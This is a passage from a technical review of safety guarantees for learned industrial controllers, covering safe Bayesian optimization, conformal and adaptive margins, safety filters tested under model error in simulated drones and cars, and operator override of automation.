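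They then ran several versions of the search 10,000 times on each function. For the versions that used a valid formula, they aimed for at most a 1% chance of an unsafe trial.

| Version | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Same, worst function | Runs that did not get started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
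| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO (the proposed repair) | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

With the norm bound set too low, the average failure rate was still below 1%, but the rate for the worst function was 13%. The theorem's 1% guarantee applies to each function, and a plant owner has only one plant, so an average over 100 plants offers little reassurance. Setting the bound very high does not solve the problem either, because with a bound of twice the true norm, two thirds of the runs did not start.

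In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that ordinary engineering knowledge cannot currently supply a reliable bound on the RKHS norm. An engineer might know that raising a setpoint by 1°F warms the supply water by at most 1.5°F, but there is no known way to turn such facts into such a bound.

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, uses that kind of fact directly. It needs the steepest possible slope L of the function and the largest possible measurement error E. If setting x gave a reading y, then for an upper limit on temperature, LoSBO allows a new setting x′ when

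y + E + L · |x′ − x| ≤ limit

With y = 44.0°F, E = 0.2°F and L = 1.5, the setpoint may rise by up to 0.53°F before the next reading. The Gaussian process still helps choose among the allowed settings, but a bad fit cannot make the search unsafe. The proof takes a few lines and its conclusion is certain, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with high probability.

LoSBO achieved its perfect record in the table with a correct value of L. The researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do for a real plant. They suggest deriving L from physics or a detailed simulation, since estimating it from trials would require those trials to be safe already. If L is too low, LoSBO loses its guarantee, just as SafeOpt does.

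### Estimating the norm from data

Measurements alone give only a lower bound on the function's norm, because the function could have a sharp spike between two measured points. Researchers have tried to derive an upper bound from weaker assumptions. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) assume that randomly generated functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the real one.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) improved the method. The software generates 1,000 random functions that match the measurements so far, to within the noise, and calculates the norm of each. It can discard nearly 80 of the largest norms and use the largest one left as B. The random functions become more alike as measurements accumulate, so the estimate tightens. With the settings the researchers used, the theorem gives 99% confidence that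 B is high enough with a probability of at least 90%. In a test on 200 artificial functions, B was too low twice. The researchers also tuned the balancing controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials, all safe.

The theorem assumes that the real function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions, which Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge amounts to a prior belief about the function. Their 200 test functions were also random sums of kernel bumps, so the test is weak evidence about a plant whose behaviour such sums rarely resemble. As a simple example of sharp change, they note that a disturbance dies out if a controller setting multiplies it by 0.9999 at every step, but grows without limit if the factor is 1.0001.

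To make the search less cautious, the researchers also estimate separate norms for small regions around the settings already tried. They point out that functions are often smoother there than in unsafe regions. But such a region can extend past the settings tried, towards the point where the function becomes steep.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, by Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), replaces random functions with extrapolation. The software measures the function on finer and finer grids. On each grid, it calculates the squared norm of the simplest function that fits the measurements. This squared norm rises towards the true one as the grid gets finer. If grid spacings of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 gave 84, 96 and 99, they would fit the curve 100 − 100h², where h is the spacing. The curve reaches 100 at h = 0, so the estimated norm is √100 = 10.

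Wenzel and colleagues prove that the remaining gap shrinks at a predictable rate if the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. But the first grid has to be fine enough for that rate to apply, and a feature narrower than the grid spacing could still be missed. The method also needs noise-free measurements and permission to sample anywhere. That suits engineers who are replacing a slow predictive controller with a fast approximation, since they can compute the original controller's output at any point without risk. In a working chiller plant, the sensors are noisy and some grid points might be the unsafe settings the method is meant to help avoid.

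### Why ensembles can agree and be wrong

The Trane controller took its margin from the disagreement among ten networks, and no theorem links such disagreement to the size of the error. A simple model shows what can go wrong. Let each of n networks make errors with standard deviation s, and let ρ be the correlation between any two networks' errors. Then

typical error of the average = s · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

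typical disagreement = s · √(1 − ρ)

The table uses s = 0.5°F and ten networks. The last column is the chance that an action that was only just accepted with a margin of one standard deviation breaks the limit.

| Correlation ρ | Typical error of the average | Typical disagreement | Chance of breaking the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16°F | 0.50°F | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 0.37°F | 0.35°F | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.48°F | 0.16°F | 37% |

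As the networks share more of their error, the average becomes less accurate while the margin shrinks. Adding networks hardly helps. With ρ = 0.9, even a million networks would leave a typical error of 0.47°F. Engineers can't work out ρ from the disagreement between networks, so they have to compare the predictions with what the plant did.

Training each model on a different random sample of the data makes the models' errors less alike. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind by Maragno and co-authors, which accepts an action only if a set share of the models, such as 90%, predict that it stays within limits. There is some evidence that the accepted actions usually comply and that adding models helps. But Ovalle and colleagues point out that the method has no formal guarantee, particularly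 when the data are poor or the models have the wrong form. Resampling also cannot add data missing from the log, so if the old controller never changed a setpoint, that setpoint is constant in every sample.

### What a 5% miss rate allows

Conformal prediction sets the margin from a model's errors on data that were not used to train it, so it also accounts for errors shared by a whole ensemble. An engineer might set aside 99 past decisions and calculate how far the reading rose above the prediction in each. The margin is the 95th smallest of these errors. If the next error is exchangeable with them, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely, it has a 5% chance of being among the five largest. The reading then does not exceed the prediction plus the margin with a probability of at least 95%. This proof works for any model and does not require the errors to follow a bell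 curve. For example, a network that always predicts 1.5°F too low gets a margin of 1.5°F.

A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so a 5% miss rate allows about 14 misses a day. A miss leads to a violation only if the predicted upper bound was close to the limit, but it often will be when the controller saves energy by running near the limit.

The misses can cluster. The 5% miss rate is an average over all conditions, so a model could miss 20% of the time in the hottest quarter of hours and never otherwise. Fourteen misses in a row would mean more than an hour of warm water. Predictions that cover the next 15 minutes also overlap, so one brief peak can cause three misses. A miss of 10°F counts the same as one of 0.1°F. A stricter rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 set-aside decisions and still allows about two misses a week. That could be acceptable for office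 comfort but not for a limit that keeps a chiller from freezing.

### When the controller changes its own data

Data from April are not exchangeable with data from July. A learned controller can also break exchangeability without any change in the weather. If the set-aside data come from the old rules, which kept many settings constant, the errors and the resulting margin will be small. That small margin can then allow the learned controller to choose settings that the old rules never used, where errors are larger. Trakas and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because the margin influences the command, which influences the error that the margin has to cover.

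One solution is to recalibrate after each change to the controller, using many independent runs. Simulated robots can provide these by repeating a run thousands of times, but a plant has only one continuous history to draw data from.

Adaptive versions do not assume exchangeability and instead adjust the margin as misses occur. Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to SafeOpt, using a running score that rises by η(1 − a) after an unsafe trial and falls by ηa after a safe one. Here η is the step size, and a is a target somewhat below the permitted rate of unsafe trials. A higher score widens the band around the prediction. Once the score reaches 1, the algorithm may use only the settings known at the start to be safe. Over a planned number of trials, the share of unsafe ones can't exceed the permitted rate, whatever the function is. If the safety measurements are noisy, a more cautious version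 stays within this limit with a chosen probability.

The guarantee still allows a long run of unsafe trials. With 288 trials, a permitted rate of 5%, η = 0.1 and a starting score of zero, the paper's formula sets *a* to about 1.2%. Eleven unsafe trials could then occur in a row before the score passed 1, which would take 55 minutes at one trial every five minutes. The algorithm would then have to keep to the known safe settings for about six hours. In a plant, those settings would also have to be safe in any weather, and in the Trane trials even the old sequence of operations broke some of its limits.

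Trakas and colleagues tested an adaptive conformal method on their simulated robot. The method aims to keep the long-run frequency of errors larger than the margin at 30%. It broke the safety condition in only 15.8% of steps, but in 99.5% of the 200 runs the risk of such an error rose above 30% at some moment. A plant owner may care about the risk at each moment, which the method was not designed to limit.

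### Certifying a margin during operation

Trakas and colleagues' own method lowers its margin only when it has evidence that a smaller one is enough. The evidence takes the form of an e-value, a score that rarely becomes large if the smaller margin is inadequate. To show that errors exceed a candidate margin less than 10% of the time, the software starts the score at 1. It multiplies the score by 1.05 after each step without such an error and by 0.55 after each step with one. If the true risk is 10%, the average multiplier is

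0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow, and at higher risks it tends to shrink. In either case it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. When it does reach 20, the software certifies the margin. This takes at least 62 steps, or about five hours with one decision every five minutes. A single error larger than the margin undoes about 12 clean steps.

Engineers can check the score after every step, although checking this often would invalidate an ordinary significance test. The proof does not require the steps to be independent or the conditions to stay constant, so it holds even when the controller influences its own data.

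However, the certificate shows only that the risk was below 10% at some moment during the test. In an example with simulated share prices, the software certified one margin on day 725, and its risk later rose above the limit again. Before using a certified margin, the controller therefore needs a bound on how much the risk can have grown:

growth in risk ≤ Lₓ · (change in state) + Lᵤ · (change in command) + Δ

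Lₓ and Lᵤ are known constants, and Δ covers changes in the disturbances. In several of the robot tests, the software certified margins at a risk of 25% and used them only while this formula limited the rise in risk to at most 5 percentage points. Otherwise it went back to the largest margin. No run exceeded the 30% risk limit. The average margin fell to about half the maximum with a growth bound tailored to the maze's walls and obstacles, but only to 97% of the maximum with a crude bound in the same setting.

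In a chiller plant, someone would need to know in advance how much the risk can grow when the weather changes or a technician cleans a heat exchanger. Very low risks also take a long time to certify. Keeping the chance of any excessive error below 1% a day requires a risk per decision of about 0.0035%. Even with the fastest scoring rule that the method permits, certifying that rate at the same 5% error level would take about 86,000 decisions in a row without an excessive error, or about ten months. The calculation is essentially the same as the one for failure-free operating hours.

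### How the search selects errors

Picking the best of thousands of candidates also exploits the constraint model's errors. Ovalle and colleagues warn that optimizers do this systematically, even when the errors are small, so the best permitted action often breaks the real limit.

For example, take a 45°F limit, prediction errors with a standard deviation of 0.5°F and a margin of one standard deviation. An action passes if its predicted temperature is at most 44.5°F. If the action would really give 46°F, the model has to underestimate it by at least 1.5°F, or three standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.13%. But if the program checks 1,000 such actions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

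1 − (1 − 0.00135)^1000 = 74%

Warmer water usually takes less energy to make, so an action that passes by mistake may also look like the cheapest one available.

Errors for similar actions tend to be correlated, which makes a mistake less likely in any one cycle. The table shows the effect when all 1,000 actions share part of the error variance.

| Share of error variance in common | Chance that at least one bad action passes | Average number that pass when any do |
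|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 2 |
| 50% | 17% | 8 |
| 90% | 2% | 70 |
| 100% | 0.13% | 1,000 |

The expected number of bad actions that pass is about 1.35 per search in every row. When errors are highly correlated, bad actions pass in few searches, but in large numbers when they do. If the shared error comes from a dirty heat exchanger, it will still be there in the next cycle.

A wider margin helps, but it has to grow with the number of candidates. If errors are independent, doubling the margin to 1.0°F cuts the chance from 74% to 3%. At that margin, the chance rises to 96% with 100,000 candidates, about as many as the Trane controller scored.

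Such a search affects some guarantees more than others. If the norm bound is correct, SafeOpt's band covers every setting at once, so searching does not weaken it. Trakas and colleagues count errors on commands that the controller actually sent, so their data include the effect of selection. Ordinary conformal prediction covers one new case that resembles the set-aside cases, and the candidate that a search selects is not such a case. An engineer could divide the 5% among all the candidates, but this would take about 20,000 set-aside decisions, or 69 days of data, for 1,000 candidates and 19 years of data for 100,000. The set-aside decisions would also have to resemble the candidates, most of which no controller has tried.

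Ovalle and colleagues deal with selection by making an assumption. Their program accepts an action only if the whole conformal interval is within the limits, and they prove that an accepted action complies with at least the chosen probability. They assume that, both among actions that comply and among those that don't, passing the check does not change the probability that the interval contains the true value. They state this explicitly for actions that comply. It can't hold for an action that violates the limits, such as one that would really give 46°F, because such an action passes only when its interval misses the true value. In their experiments, the method consistently reached its target rate of compliance, which is encouraging for the problems they tested, but the assumption may be less accurate in a larger search or with a model that is poor in some regions.

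### Keeping the search near familiar data

Restricting the search to familiar settings reduces both the number of candidates and the size of the model's errors, and the smaller errors improve safety much more. In the 45°F example, cutting the candidates from 1,000 to 100 lowers the chance that a bad action passes from 74% to 13%. Keeping all 1,000 but reducing the standard deviation of the errors from 0.5°F to 0.3°F lowers it to 0.7%, even though the margin also shrinks to 0.3°F.

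Ovalle and colleagues make the margin depend on the action. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors, then use conformal prediction to scale its output. If the scaling factor is 2, an action with a predicted error of 0.2°F gets a margin of 0.4°F, and one with a predicted error of 0.6°F gets 1.2°F. The larger margins steer the search away from regions where the first model is known to be inaccurate. But the second model also learns from the log, so its predictions are least reliable for settings that the log does not contain.

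Trust-region methods, which Ovalle and colleagues also discuss, keep the optimizer near the data. It searches a small region where the learned model is accurate, checks the result against the real system, updates the model and then moves or resizes the region. Standard versions need noise-free data, a smooth model and the freedom to query the real system, but in a plant every query is a real command. A limit on how far a valve may move per cycle differs from a trust region because it restricts only the size of each step. After ten permitted steps in the same direction, the plant can be far from any setting in the log.

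In the Chinese server rooms and power stations, a large enough predicted saving could outweigh the penalty on unfamiliar settings. A firm boundary prevents this, but it also excludes any savings that lie outside it. It would have ruled out the colder condenser water that saved energy in the Trane trials.

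## Experiments in which the constraint model is wrong

Researchers can deliberately violate a guarantee's assumptions, usually in simulation, to test what happens when they fail. A constraint model can go wrong in three ways. It can have the wrong dynamics and so mispredict how the plant responds to a command. It can have the right dynamics but receive false sensor readings. Or it can predict correctly but omit a limit that matters. Most of the experiments below test wrong dynamics, and most use simulated vehicles or drones.

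### A microgrid and a distillation column

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) used a neural network to control the voltage of a solar inverter in a microgrid, a local network of generators, batteries and loads that can run with or without the main grid. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 V. Every 3.2 milliseconds, a Simplex decision module used a barrier function to check whether a conventional controller should take over. They tested the system on a detailed simulator used in the power industry.

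An attack algorithm altered the neural controller's inputs to make its commands worse. From 100,000 starting states, it found eight harmful inputs for one version of the grid, six for another and five for a third. All 19 led to a voltage violation when the neural controller ran alone, but none did when the system could switch to the conventional controller. Control usually returned to the neural controller within a tenth of a second.

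However, the attack algorithm searched for inputs that would trigger the switch, so the decision module could recognise every input in the sample. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the conventional controller could recover in time. The module's model was also very accurate, with voltage predictions within 0.21% of the simulator's. In a separate test, a dummy controller kept raising the voltage, and the module switched at 492.1 V on average, 2.3 V below the limit. A model error of 1%, or 4.8 V, could have eliminated that gap. Damare and colleagues left uncertain dynamics to future work.

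In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) let a large language model choose purity targets for a simulated 40-stage distillation column. Before each change, a gate copies the column's state, simulates the next 30 minutes and checks nine limits. If the simulated column would break a limit, the gate substitutes the last targets it accepted. After a 20% rise in feed flow, the gate blocked none of the 120 proposals at the normal operating point, 23 of 120 at a second point and 25 of 120 at a third. At the second point, the worst run's accumulated purity error fell from 11.5 to 0.8.

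This gate's model is a copy of the simulated column, so its dynamics are exact, although it assumes that the feed will not change again. Even so, rounding errors of about 0.00000001 made the gate reject starting states whose purity was exactly at the limit, until Rosenthal added a small tolerance. In a larger set of tests, 534 of the gate's 590 interventions occurred because the target purity equalled the safety limit. No model of a real column is accurate to eight decimal places, so engineers would need to set the target some distance from the limit.

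Other plant simulations test the controller more than its safeguards. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) simulates a chemical reactor that has to stay below 480 K because a second reaction becomes significant at that temperature. A learned controller with a poor starting policy exceeded this limit in three of ten test episodes.

### A margin that fails when the controller changes

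*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) measured how well a calibrated margin covers a model's errors when the controller changes. Kushwaha and Biron fitted a model to flights of simulated quadrotors (drones with four rotors) and set the margin to cover 95% of the model's errors. The margin covered 94% to 96% of errors on new flights by the controller that had collected the data, but as little as 3% on flights by controllers trained later.

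The cause was the same lack of variation as in the logs from Google's server floor and the Trane sites. Random noise added by the original controller made up only about 3% of the variance in its commands. The drone's state determined the rest, so the fitting procedure could not separate the effect of a command from the effect of the state that prompted it. The model's estimates of how the four motors affect vertical speed were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%. The last estimate has the wrong sign, so in the model, running that motor faster makes the drone sink.

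Kushwaha and Biron tried two repairs. The first was to use much stronger random variation during data collection, which reduced the motor errors to between −25% and +12% and raised typical coverage on the quadrotor tasks to between 88% and 96%. The second was to keep the bad model and recalibrate the margin on the new controller's flights. This restored coverage, but the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13 and took up much of the drone's ability to correct its altitude.

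Recalibration is the easier repair for a plant owner because it needs only ordinary operating data. But if the model has learned little about a valve's effect, the recalibrated margin may be too wide to leave the controller any useful choice. The better repair requires deliberately varying the plant's operation, which few owners allow, and in the simulations it also made occasional loss of control more likely.

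### Extra weight and less grip

Kushwaha and Biron next changed the drone without changing the filter's model. The table shows the share of episodes in which a hovering drone broke a limit that the filter was meant to enforce.

| Change to the drone | Learned controller with filter | Learned controller, no filter | Controller trained with penalties, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% | 0% |
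| Commands arrive one step late | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Constant downward force, 3% of weight | 0% | 18% | 1% |
| 5% lighter | 26% | 61% | 0% |
| 5% heavier | 100% | 100% | 65% |

The filter coped with a downward force of 3% of the drone's weight but failed every time the drone's mass was increased by 5%. Thrust could vary by only 10% above or below the level needed to hover, so the extra mass used up half of the spare thrust. The controllers trained with penalties did better in both tests that changed the drone's mass, perhaps because they had learned to fly further from the limits.

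The researchers then replaced the filter's learned model with the simulator's own physical model, whose one-step errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller. The heavier drone still failed in every episode. Kushwaha and Biron attribute the failures to the change in mass and the limit on thrust, not to the learned model. However, the physical model also used the original mass. The test shows that a more accurate model of the drone at its original mass does not help, but it doesn't show whether a filter with the correct mass could have used the remaining lift in time.

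Kushwaha and Biron suggest calculating, before deployment, the ratio of the largest correction available in one step to the margin. They treat a ratio below 2 as a warning. In their tests, one task worked at 1.38 and another failed at 0.91. The server room could cool by only 0.2°C in one step, so a margin of 0.6°C gives a ratio of about 0.3.

In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) tested a small simulated racing car on tracks with obstacles. Their learned filter treats a state as safe only if at least one of 22 emergency manoeuvres would avoid a crash. They compared it with a filter based on a simplified vehicle model that ignores tyre slip and actuator delays. In some tests they also reduced the track's friction without updating the learned models. The table shows the number of layouts on which the car crashed or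 left the track.

| Speed and friction | Layouts | Planner alone | With learned filter | With simplified-model filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s, normal | 200 | 1 | 0 | 58 |
| 4.0 m/s, normal | 200 | 12 | 0 | 70 |
| 4.0 m/s, 15% lower | 16 | 3 | 0 | not reported |
| 4.0 m/s, 30% lower | 16 | 7 | 1 | not reported |

The learned filter still helped on slippery tracks, but the evidence is weak. One failure in 16 layouts is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 26%, and the difference from the unfiltered planner at the lowest friction was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

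A separate cornering limit may explain part of the result. It kept the predicted sideways acceleration below 80% of what the tyres could provide at normal friction. With 15% less friction, the tyres provide 85% of their original grip, so the limit remains valid. With 30% less, they provide only 70%, so the limit allows more than they can deliver. The limit gave protection up to a known amount of change, as a fixed range on a chiller setpoint does.

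With the simplified model, the filter did much more harm than good. At 3.5 m/s, the planner alone was unsafe on 1 of 200 layouts; with the filter, it was unsafe on 58. The filter reliably enforced its condition, but that condition was based on a model that did not match the car being driven. A plant owner therefore cannot assume that an imperfect safety filter is better than none, especially if the original controller rarely breaks a limit.

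The learned filter also failed at 6 m/s. At that speed the front tyres reached the limit of their grip, the calculated effect of steering on the distance to the wall changed sign, and the filter steered into the wall. An error in the size of an effect makes a correction too weak or too strong, and a wider margin can make up for a weak one. But if the sign is wrong, the correction pushes the wrong way, and a wider margin can make it push harder. For some units in the hotel simulator, the calculated effect of the cooling valve also had the wrong sign.

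Errors in different parts of a filter can also add up. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) compares a filter that learns directly which actions are safe with one that also relies on a learned model of the system. The second was less safe, probably because the model's errors combined with those of the learned barrier. Large disturbances can leave a filter without a valid plan. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this happened to a conventional predictive filter under high noise, even on a very simple simulated system. Wabersich and Zeilinger had warned of this failure.

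### How earlier intervention can reduce safety

When engineers doubt a model, they often make the safeguard intervene sooner. This works only if the controller that takes over can handle the plant's state at that earlier point.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, simulated a car overtaking another on a road with oncoming traffic. They trained five safety filters that differed only in their random starting weights. Each filter had a learned estimate of how safe a state was, with zero as the boundary, and a learned backup policy that drove the car when the estimate was too low.

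During training, the backup took over only when the estimated safety of the next state fell to zero or below, so it learned mostly from situations where the car was already close to danger. The researchers then measured how much each filter overestimated the safety its backup could achieve, and raised that filter's takeover threshold above zero, by enough to cover about 94% of those overestimates.

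| Filter | Takeover threshold | Runs with a violation, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 11 |
| No filter | none | 23 |

The filters that intervened earlier had more violations. Filter 2 had a violation rate of 22%, against 2% for filter 3. Tabbara and colleagues think this is probably because filter 2 handed control to its backup while the car was still far from danger. The backup had seen few such states in training, so its commands there were unpredictable and sometimes caused a crash that the original controller might have avoided. Filter 2's higher threshold also activated the backup more often, which gave it more chances to make such a mistake.

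The researchers did not test this explanation separately, and a simpler one also fits the table. A filter gets a high threshold when its backup performs much worse than predicted, so filter 2 may have had the worst backup. Running filter 2 with filter 3's threshold would help separate the two explanations. Making the same filter more cautious did not steadily reduce violations, which is some evidence for the first explanation, but with 50 runs per setting, chance could also have produced that pattern.

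The old rules in a chiller plant are less exposed to this problem because they have run the plant in ordinary conditions for years. However, a learned controller can take the plant to settings the old rules never used, such as much colder condenser water, and an early handover may then start from a state in which the old rules have never run the plant. Engineers can test this by deliberately handing control back from a range of states in mild weather.

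### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

Tabbara and colleagues also combined their five filters into an ensemble. The original controller stayed in control as long as at least one filter rated the next state as safe. When none did, the backup with the highest safety estimate took over. The ensemble had two violations in 50 runs, about as few as the best single filter, and using it did not require knowing in advance which filter was best.

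These results do not show that disagreement within an ensemble reveals unfamiliar conditions, because the study did not compare disagreement with error. Its rule also intervenes later when the filters disagree, whereas the Trane controller responded to disagreement by widening its margin. The two designs share little beyond using several networks, so the good result on the highway does not support the Trane margin.

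Kushwaha and Biron found a more direct warning sign, which needs only one model. They measured how far each new controller's commands were from those the original controller would have given in the same state. As this difference grew, the margin covered less of the model's error. The rank correlation was −0.90 on one quadrotor task and −0.80 on another (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship), but it weakened to −0.65 and −0.46 after the model was fitted to more varied data. A plant operator could calculate the difference between the learned controller's commands and those of the old rules in every cycle, but it would not reveal a change in the plant itself.

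Another approach, taken by UNISafe, is to treat unfamiliar states as unsafe. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) consider this earlier method too cautious because an unfamiliar state may be harmless. After each step, their own filter compares the safety it predicted with a new estimate based on where the car ended up. It raises the takeover threshold if it has overestimated safety too often, and lowers the threshold again after a run of good predictions.

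The filter was trained on a simulated car with constant speed and exact steering, and both were then disturbed at random. The speed could fall to zero or double from one step to the next. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of about 600, in which the estimated safety was below the required level.

| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
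| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Disturbed speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Disturbed steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both disturbed | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The adaptive filter did better in all four cases. But it used the backup about twice as often as the fixed filter in familiar conditions, so some of its advantage may come from being stricter in general. In a harder task with camera images, it cut steps below the safety level from 140 per 1,000 to between 20 and 54, depending on its settings. With either filter, the car reached only about one goal per run in this task, compared with six without a filter.

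The main weakness of this test is that a "violation" means a low value from the learned safety estimate, not a collision. Huriot and colleagues used the same estimate to control the car, correct the filter and score the result. If the estimate was too high near an obstacle, both the filter and the score would have missed the danger. The pipe sensor in the Trane trials could cause the same problem.

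Kushwaha and Biron tested an adaptive margin on two simulated running robots with a limit on forward speed, which the simulator measured directly. With a fixed margin, the robots exceeded the limit in 32% and 72% of steps. When the margin adapted during training, these rates fell to 2.4% and 0.0%. About 80% of the first robot's episodes still contained at least one violation, because even a low rate per step makes a violation likely over a long episode.

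### False readings and missing limits

The drone and car experiments changed mass, friction, speed and steering, but not the sensors. The microgrid attack altered inputs, but it targeted the neural controller rather than the decision module. These results therefore do not show how a safeguard behaves when its own readings are wrong, even though sensor faults were a regular problem in the Trane trials.

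Chervonyi and colleagues designed a simulated chiller plant suitable for these experiments, so that researchers could add sensor noise and drift, change the weather and vary the equipment. They did not release the code, and their published experiments compare three learning algorithms on tasks such as choosing the number of chillers. A useful test would make the supply-water sensor's reading drift down by 2°F and record how far the true temperature rose before any safeguard reacted.

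In the drone study, one false jump in the recorded heading distorted the whole fitted model. The software recorded heading as an angle between −180° and 180°, so a drone that turned slightly past 180° appeared to spin almost all the way round in one step. Kushwaha and Biron fixed this easily once they had found the cause, but the reading was within the sensor's normal range, so a range check would not have caught it.

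The same study measured the effect of leaving limits out of the filter. For three-dimensional flight, the filter covered altitude and, in one task, rotation about the vertical axis, but not speed or tilt. With the drone unchanged, the filter prevented every violation of the limits it covered, but the drone still broke at least one of the full set of limits in 6.3% of steps when hovering and 12.6% when following a path. Without any filter, the figures were almost the same (7.0% and 12.2%). Controllers trained with penalties for every limit broke none.

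A penalty can complement a filter by discouraging violations of limits that are hard to build into the filter. But someone still has to list those limits, and the facility managers in the Trane trials found that difficult. Researchers need the full list to count violations, so experiments like this one can study only known limits and cannot estimate how often a real plant's list is incomplete.

### From vehicles to slow plants

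Some of these findings probably carry over to plants, because they depend on how the safeguards work rather than on the physics of flight. A model fitted to a log with little variation misjudges the effect of commands, whether the data come from a drone or a chiller. A filter with too little spare power cannot correct a fault, and no filter enforces a limit that nobody wrote down.

The failure rates from the racing simulation do not apply to a server room. A car can usually become safe by stopping, and in the simulation every emergency manoeuvre brought the car to rest within half a second, so the filter could check each one to the end. Stopping the cooling does not make a server room safe, because the servers keep producing heat.

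A slow plant gives people and software more time to notice an error. The microgrid's decision module switched about nine milliseconds before a violation would have occurred, whereas a building's water temperature may take many minutes to reach its limit. But slow responses also make errors harder to trace, since a reading may depend on several commands from the previous hour. Adaptive filters need quick feedback, but a controller that acts every five minutes takes more than two days to collect as many observations as one 600-step run of the simulated car.

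A log also covers a smaller share of the possible combinations of values when there are more variables. The racing model had six state variables and the highway model ten. Rosenthal's column has 82, and according to the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, a distillation column may have hundreds. Extra sensors can help to expose a faulty reading, but only if the software compares their readings.

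Repeated trials are the hardest part to reproduce in a real plant. Kushwaha and Biron certify a finished controller and its margin by running them repeatedly from fresh starting conditions. To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of episodes are unsafe, their procedure needs 100 episodes with no more than one unsafe. A simulator can produce these quickly. If one episode is a day of plant operation, the test takes more than three months, during which the weather changes and the heat exchangers get dirtier. The certificate covers only the conditions during those episodes, and the test must be repeated after any update to the controller.

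## Studies of operators who supervise and override automation

When a constraint model is wrong and no automatic check detects it, an operator has to notice the problem and take over. Psychologists were studying such takeovers decades before plants used learned controllers. In many of their experiments, people took over less well when automation had been handling more of the task. Researchers disagree about whether the same is true of experienced crews in real control rooms.

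### What a working override requires

Besides an off switch, an operator needs a display that clearly shows which controller is in charge. An operator who thinks the learned controller is off when it is on may change a setpoint by hand, only for the controller to change it back five minutes later. One who thinks it is on when it is off may wait for it to correct a problem.

Operators also need the authority to stop the controller without asking anyone. The ENEOS operators had this authority but sometimes phoned a colleague first, and in a fast emergency a call could use up much of the time available to act.

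The transfer should not jolt the equipment. Suppose the learned controller has been setting a fan directly, at 70%, and a conventional control loop takes over. If that loop has been running in the background, its integral term has been adding up errors that it could not correct, and its own command may have drifted to 40%. Switching over would then cut the fan speed by 30 percentage points at once. Engineers prevent this by resetting the integral term at the moment of transfer:

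integral term = current command − Kp · e

If Kp is 5 percentage points per °C and the room is 2°C too warm, the proportional term contributes 10 points. The integral term therefore starts at 60, which makes the first command 70%, and the fan changes speed gradually from there. But a smooth transfer briefly preserves the learned controller's last command, which may be causing the trouble.

The fallback controller must also be ready to take over, with working sensors, available equipment and up-to-date settings. If nobody has used it for a year, it may still have settings for a pump the owner has since replaced. Finally, the system needs a rule for switching back, such as the manual restart in the Trane trials.

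Even if all of this works, stopping the learned controller only ends its commands and does not make the plant safe. A chiller that the controller has switched off stays off until something restarts it, and if the software stops sending commands, the last setpoint it sent may stay in effect. The fallback controller, the operator or a safety instrumented system still has to bring the plant back within its limits.

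### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why people struggle to supervise and override automation. Bainbridge argued that designers see operators as unreliable and automate as much as they can, which leaves people with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These include monitoring the automation and taking over when something goes wrong.

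Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, but after a long period of monitoring may make it swing back and forth around the target, as a beginner would. The operator then has trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own last action. Faults also tend to require unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill to take over than to run the process normally.

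Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been monitoring has much less information to act on if they must respond quickly to an alarm.

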